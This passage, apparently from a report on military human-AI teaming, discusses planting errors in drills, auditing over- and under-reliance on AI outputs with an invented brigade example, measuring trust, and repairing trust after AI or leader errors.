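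Errors are also likely to be rarer in service than in a drill. In the drill, eight of the first crew's 13 halts were correct. If only 1% of real outputs are wrong and the crew behaves the same way, it would make about eight correct halts and 55 mistaken ones per 1,000 contacts. Trainers should explain this beforehand, so that the crew does not stop checking after a run of unnecessary halts. Some sessions should contain no planted errors, to test whether people keep checking.

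Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the US Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions to make leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents. In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, Stassis (2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, expects simulations and exercises to be key to operators' trust in uncrewed combat aircraft.

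A simulation in which the uncrewed aircraft never fails could raise airmen's trust in an unreliable aircraft as much as in a reliable one. Airmen should see the aircraft fail in the ways found in testing, at the point in a mission where it tends to fail, and practise taking over. Trainers need to reveal every planted fault at the end, because an airman who mistakes one for a real defect may warn the squadron about it. When the software changes, the unit should repeat the drill with the new version's faults.

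## Measuring whether questioning improves decisions and trust

Drills show how a crew handles errors that trainers have planted. To find out whether a questioning norm helps in everyday work, a leader also needs a record of which AI outputs the team accepted, which it rejected and which were right. Most research on such measures involved people working alone with an AI. No study reviewed here compared decisions or trust before and after a leader introduced a questioning norm, so the audit below uses invented numbers.

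### Three rates and a worked example

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the team accepts. The under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that the team rejects. Override precision is the share of overrides where the AI output was wrong.

Suppose a brigade logs 200 outputs, such as march times and unit names, before adopting a norm and 200 after. Each log contains 20 wrong outputs.

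| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 8 | 4 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 180) | 9 | 27 |
| Over-reliance rate | 40% | 20% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 15% |
| Correct overrides | 12 of 21 | 16 of 43 |
| Override precision | 57% | 37% |
| Total errors | 17 | 31 |
| Total cost, if accepting a wrong output costs 10 and rejecting a right one costs 1 | 89 | 67 |

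The last two rows are based on the assumption that every correct override leads to a right decision and every wrong override to a wrong one. But an officer can reject a wrong march time and replace it with another wrong one, so the log should also record what the team used instead.

The norm increased total errors but reduced the overall harm from them, as it would whenever accepting a wrong output does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The brigade should agree on the ratio between these two harms before anyone sees the results, so that people can't pick a ratio that supports what they already think of the norm.

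The extra overrides may have been worth making even though override precision fell. The team made 22 more overrides than before, and only four of these (18%) were correct. At a cost ratio of ten, extra overrides are worthwhile if more than one in eleven is correct. These passed that threshold, with a net gain equal to the cost of 22 wrong overrides. That gain leaves out the time spent checking, which the expected-cost rule includes. If the extra checks cost more than the gain, the norm has left the brigade worse off.

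### How much 20 wrong outputs can show

The drop in accepted errors from 8 to 4 could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, shows that a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 30% of the time if the norm had no effect. The rise in rejected correct outputs, from 9 to 27, is much harder to attribute to chance, because a gap that large would appear only about 0.3% of the time under the same assumption.

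The log gives strong evidence that the norm leads people to reject right outputs, but weak evidence that it helps them catch wrong ones. This will often happen, because a fairly good tool produces many right outputs and few wrong ones. The saving of 22 is just as uncertain. Allowing for chance, the data fit anything from a loss of about 35 to a saving of nearly 80.

The brigade would need about 80 wrong outputs in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 40% to 20%. At this error rate, it would have to log about 800 outputs before and 800 after. Blind tests with planted errors could supply the wrong outputs sooner, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

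The log also depends on someone finding out which outputs were wrong. If nobody notices an error, the output is logged as correct, which makes the team look better than it is. An auditor should recheck a random sample of accepted and rejected outputs without knowing what the team decided. Rechecking works only for outputs that have a right answer, such as march times.

Other things may change between the two periods, such as the software or the staff's experience with it. If the brigade has several sections, it could randomly choose half to start the norm two months early and compare them with the rest.

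### Whether the AI changed anyone's mind

The share of outputs people accept doesn't show whether they were right to accept or reject them. In the example, acceptance falls from 89.5% to 78.5%, and it would fall by the same amount if all 22 extra rejections had been mistakes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two other common measures, which also don't show whether people were right to change their answers. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer, so an officer who estimates three hours, sees five from the AI and settles on four has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5.

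Researchers also disagree about what counts as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies, ten of which scored only whether the final decision followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten compared the final decision with the person's first answer, and two classed the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, so typical reliance rates from this research are a poor benchmark for trained staff.

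The definition of over-reliance affects what a leader does next. Suppose officers wrote down their own answers before seeing the AI's, and in five of the eight errors they accepted, they had already made the same mistake. In the other three, they gave up a right answer. Scored by final decisions, all eight are over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where the person started out right and then changed, which leaves three. In those three cases, the officers needed a reason to keep their own figure long enough to look at the evidence again, while in the other five they needed information that neither they nor the AI had.

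An average for the whole brigade can hide opposite problems in different teams. In the quiz tournaments that Gor and colleagues ran, middling teams balanced their use of the AIs best, while a strong team used them too little and a weak one followed them too much. With nine teams this is only suggestive, but a commander who told all of them to question the AIs more would have made the strong team's problem worse.

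### Measuring trust in each relation

Shi and colleagues note that studies use "trust" to mean reliance on an AI, confidence among teammates and confidence in the institution that deploys the system. Auditors should therefore ask people about each of these separately and compare their answers with what they do.

| Who trusts whom | Survey question | Behaviour to compare | Why the behaviour can mislead |
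|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and AI | How often does the tool get march times right? | How often the officer rechecks them | The commander may require the checks |
| Officer and commander | Could I report my own mistake? | Errors that officers report in their own work | Fewer reports may mean fewer errors |
| Commander and officers | What would I delegate without checking? | Decisions left to subordinates | A busy commander may have no choice |
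| Officer and peers | Would I use this section's figures as they stand? | Rechecks of that section's work | There may be no time to recheck |
| Officer and supplier | Would they tell us about a known fault? | Faults that officers report to the supplier | Reporting may take too long |

Researchers often measure trust in the AI with the Trust in Automation Scale. People rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, including "The system is reliable" and "I am wary of the system." *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) reports two tests of the scale, each with 270 people who read about an AI application and rated it. Trust in a virtual assistant averaged 5.03 if the last phone plan it recommended was good and 3.38 if it was bad. The researchers also developed a three-item version, short enough to repeat after every exercise.

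Scores on both versions predicted whether people intended to follow the AI, but nobody in these tests had to act on its advice. One of the twelve items measures familiarity with the system, so an officer's score can rise simply because the officer has used the tool more.

Questions about trust in a colleague need different wording. Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, asked employees whether they would give a prospective colleague an important task without being able to monitor it. That question would suit a captain or commander. Borrowing a ready-made team questionnaire takes some care. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025) notes that one measure of cohesion assumes everyone works in the same place.

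Asking about trust can also change it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that false statements by language models had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group had not known about the problem and probably lost trust during the survey, when they read an example. In a staff, a captain may also not rate a commander honestly if the commander can work out who gave the rating. Answers from a section of three people can't be anonymous, so someone outside the unit should collect them and combine them with those of other sections.

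*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) argues that a trust score should be judged by whether it changes with evidence of the system's performance and whether people's actions match the risk. If an update cuts the tool's march-time errors from 10% to 2% and the staff's trust stays the same, they may not have noticed the improvement. Asking people how much they trust their own judgement is also useful, because Seth and Edmondson (2026) argue in *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team* that AI errors can undermine this too.

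People's ratings of an automated system and their behaviour towards it often change independently. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system improved people's sense of its reliability but had little effect on whether they would take its advice. A leader who measured only ratings or only behaviour would have misjudged the effect of that information.

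Messages between colleagues are a third source of evidence. Researchers have tried sentiment analysis, which scores the emotional tone of text, on military teams that use AI. But tone is hard to interpret, because officers who trust each other may be blunt, and someone who is afraid to object may write very politely. Counting the questions that led someone to open a source is more useful, and staff can do it from meeting notes without reading private messages.

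### Signs that the norm has failed

Nobody appears to have tested which signs predict that a norm of questioning automated outputs will fail. Four signs are plausible, but each also has a harmless explanation that a leader should rule out first.

Overrides may fall almost to zero, but a leader can learn little from that number without comparing it with an error rate from an independent check. If staff override three of 200 outputs and the tool is wrong on 10% of them, staff have caught at most three of about 20 errors. But if the tool is wrong on only 1%, three overrides may be enough.

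Questions can become a ritual in which the commander asks where a figure comes from, the captain answers "the division's order", and nobody opens the order. Once a week, the commander could ask to see the passage that contains the figure. If the captain finds it in a few seconds, the routine answer was probably honest.

People may hide their use of AI. Suppose 30 of 40 officers say in an anonymous survey that they used AI for a report last week, but only ten mentioned it when presenting their reports. Some may have used it for something too small to mention, such as spelling. If the gap persists after the leader has explained what to disclose, officers probably expect to get in trouble for admitting they used AI. Searching individual accounts to identify the other 20 would confirm their fears, and the monitoring might lead them to rely on AI too little, as it did Almog's freelancers.

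Questions may also keep going to the same people. If lieutenants write 40% of the reports and get 80% of the questions, their reports get an average of six times as many questions each as other people's reports. Lieutenants' reports may contain more errors, but the unit's own error records can't establish this, because people find more mistakes where they look more often. The auditor's random sample gives a fairer comparison.

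### How trust recovers

Trust in a faulty tool should not recover until someone has fixed the fault or the team has stopped using the tool for that task. But most experiments on trust repair count higher trust as success. They usually involve one person and one AI or robot, and none included a leader who had wrongly overridden an AI.

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to a leader's situation. In a computer simulation, 44 students followed a guide through two military reconnaissance missions. The guide was a human soldier for half of the students and a robot for the other half. In each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. The guide then explained either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, or that it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger. Students rated the guide from 1 to 5.

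| Explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the guide admitted an error, students again believed it meant well, although they still doubted its ability. When it said it had taken a deliberate risk, their belief that it cared about them fell even lower than it had been right after the explosion. The results were similar for human and robot guides, but with 22 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between them.

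Every mission included an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from time passing without another explosion. The difference between the two explanations is stronger evidence. However, the error explanation also attributed the error to a sensor, and some students seem to have held the sensor responsible instead of the guide, which could not happen with a captain who simply forgot a rest halt.

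Trust may therefore be harder to repair after a commander's wrong override if the commander knowingly risked other people's safety. In Gordon's experiments, leaders who gave reasons gained trust, but nobody had been put in danger. A commander who took a deliberate risk should still say so, because calling it a mistake would be dishonest and would leave the staff correcting the wrong thing. Explaining the risk before the battalion moves might help, though Kox and colleagues did not test that.

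People generally trust a robot more when it admits a fault than when it ignores it. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that was made to fail three times. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure. When the robot put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the problem than if it carried on. Acknowledgement made no significant difference when the robot froze for 15 seconds.

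A vague admission that something might have gone wrong worked about as well as an exact diagnosis followed by a correction. This calls for caution, because a vague admission gives people much less to act on. *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit when an AI assistant reported its mistakes to people building LEGO cars, and early reports tended to work better.

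Explanations may affect behaviour more than apologies do, even when trust ratings are similar. TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* describes an online experiment by Björn Konopka and Manuel Wiesche with 261 people. After a simulated error, apologies and follow-up questions restored trust about as well as explanations of the AI's reasoning, but more people kept using the AI after an explanation. Continued use was the better decision only if the AI's later outputs were correct. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an apology improved people's view of how a robot communicated more than their view of its competence.

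Attempts to repair trust after a failure may not fully restore it. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure. The World Economic Forum (2023) summarised an experiment with 240 people in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after three mistakes. It is therefore risky for a supplier to promise that an update has solved a problem unless someone has tested the update.

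Experiments with two people and one AI show that trust in a human teammate can survive a loss of trust in the AI. For *Towards ethical AI*, Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 40 such teams complete three simulated missions. Unethical actions by the AI lowered trust in both the AI and the team, and neither an apology nor a denial repaired it effectively. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, trust in the AI returned to its first-mission level by the third mission, and the AI's conduct was mostly unrelated to people's trust in each other. Those teammates had not chosen the AI or vouched for its work, so a captain who told the staff that an AI draft was sound may lose more trust when it turns out to be wrong.

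If so, the captain should admit it. Maliqi and colleagues showed 204 Swiss employees a job interview in which a candidate was accused of sending a sensitive email to a whole department. People trusted her more when she apologised than when she denied it, and this difference remained after they read something good about her. They also expected their own team to work better with her in it. She was a stranger in a video, so the experiment does not show how much an apology helps between people who have worked together for years.

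### A debrief after an error

When people discover an error, they may blame the AI because it can't object, or the most junior person who handled its output. A debrief can avoid this by examining the AI's output, the check and the leader's decision separately. The table applies this approach to a four-hour march.

| What to examine | The team accepted a wrong output | The leader overrode a right output |
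|---|---|---|
| AI output | The tool gave three hours | The tool gave four hours |
| Check | The captain recalculated two of the three legs and said so | The captain forgot a rest halt and got three hours |
| Leader's decision | The commander sent the order with one leg unchecked | The commander used the captain's figure without comparing the two calculations |
| Possible remedy | Check the longest leg first | Compare the figures leg by leg when they disagree |

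In the first case, the tool made an error but the captain reported the gap honestly. Punishing the captain would teach others to say they had checked everything. The commander's decision may also have been reasonable. If the tool had been wrong on only 2% of legs and a late arrival would have done little harm, leaving one leg unchecked was a sensible risk that turned out badly. The staff should judge the decision by what the commander knew at the time, which is easier if the log recorded it.

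In the second case, the tool made no error. A team that reviews only bad AI outputs would never hold this debrief, so the staff would keep believing that the override had saved them. The commander should tell everyone who heard the original doubt that the AI's figure was right. Otherwise people will hear only about the tool's failures and won't learn when they were wrong to reject its work.

The commander could begin the debrief with their own decision, though it is usually better for a leader to speak last. Saying "I didn't ask how you got three hours" makes it easier for the captain to mention the rest halt. This order is a suggestion, since none of the repair experiments tested a debrief.

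Before the meeting ends, someone should take responsibility for carrying out and testing each remedy. If the tool was at fault, that person can run it on past march tables and show the staff the results so they can decide how much to trust the tool. If the captain had ten minutes for a check that takes thirty, the remedy is to change the schedule.
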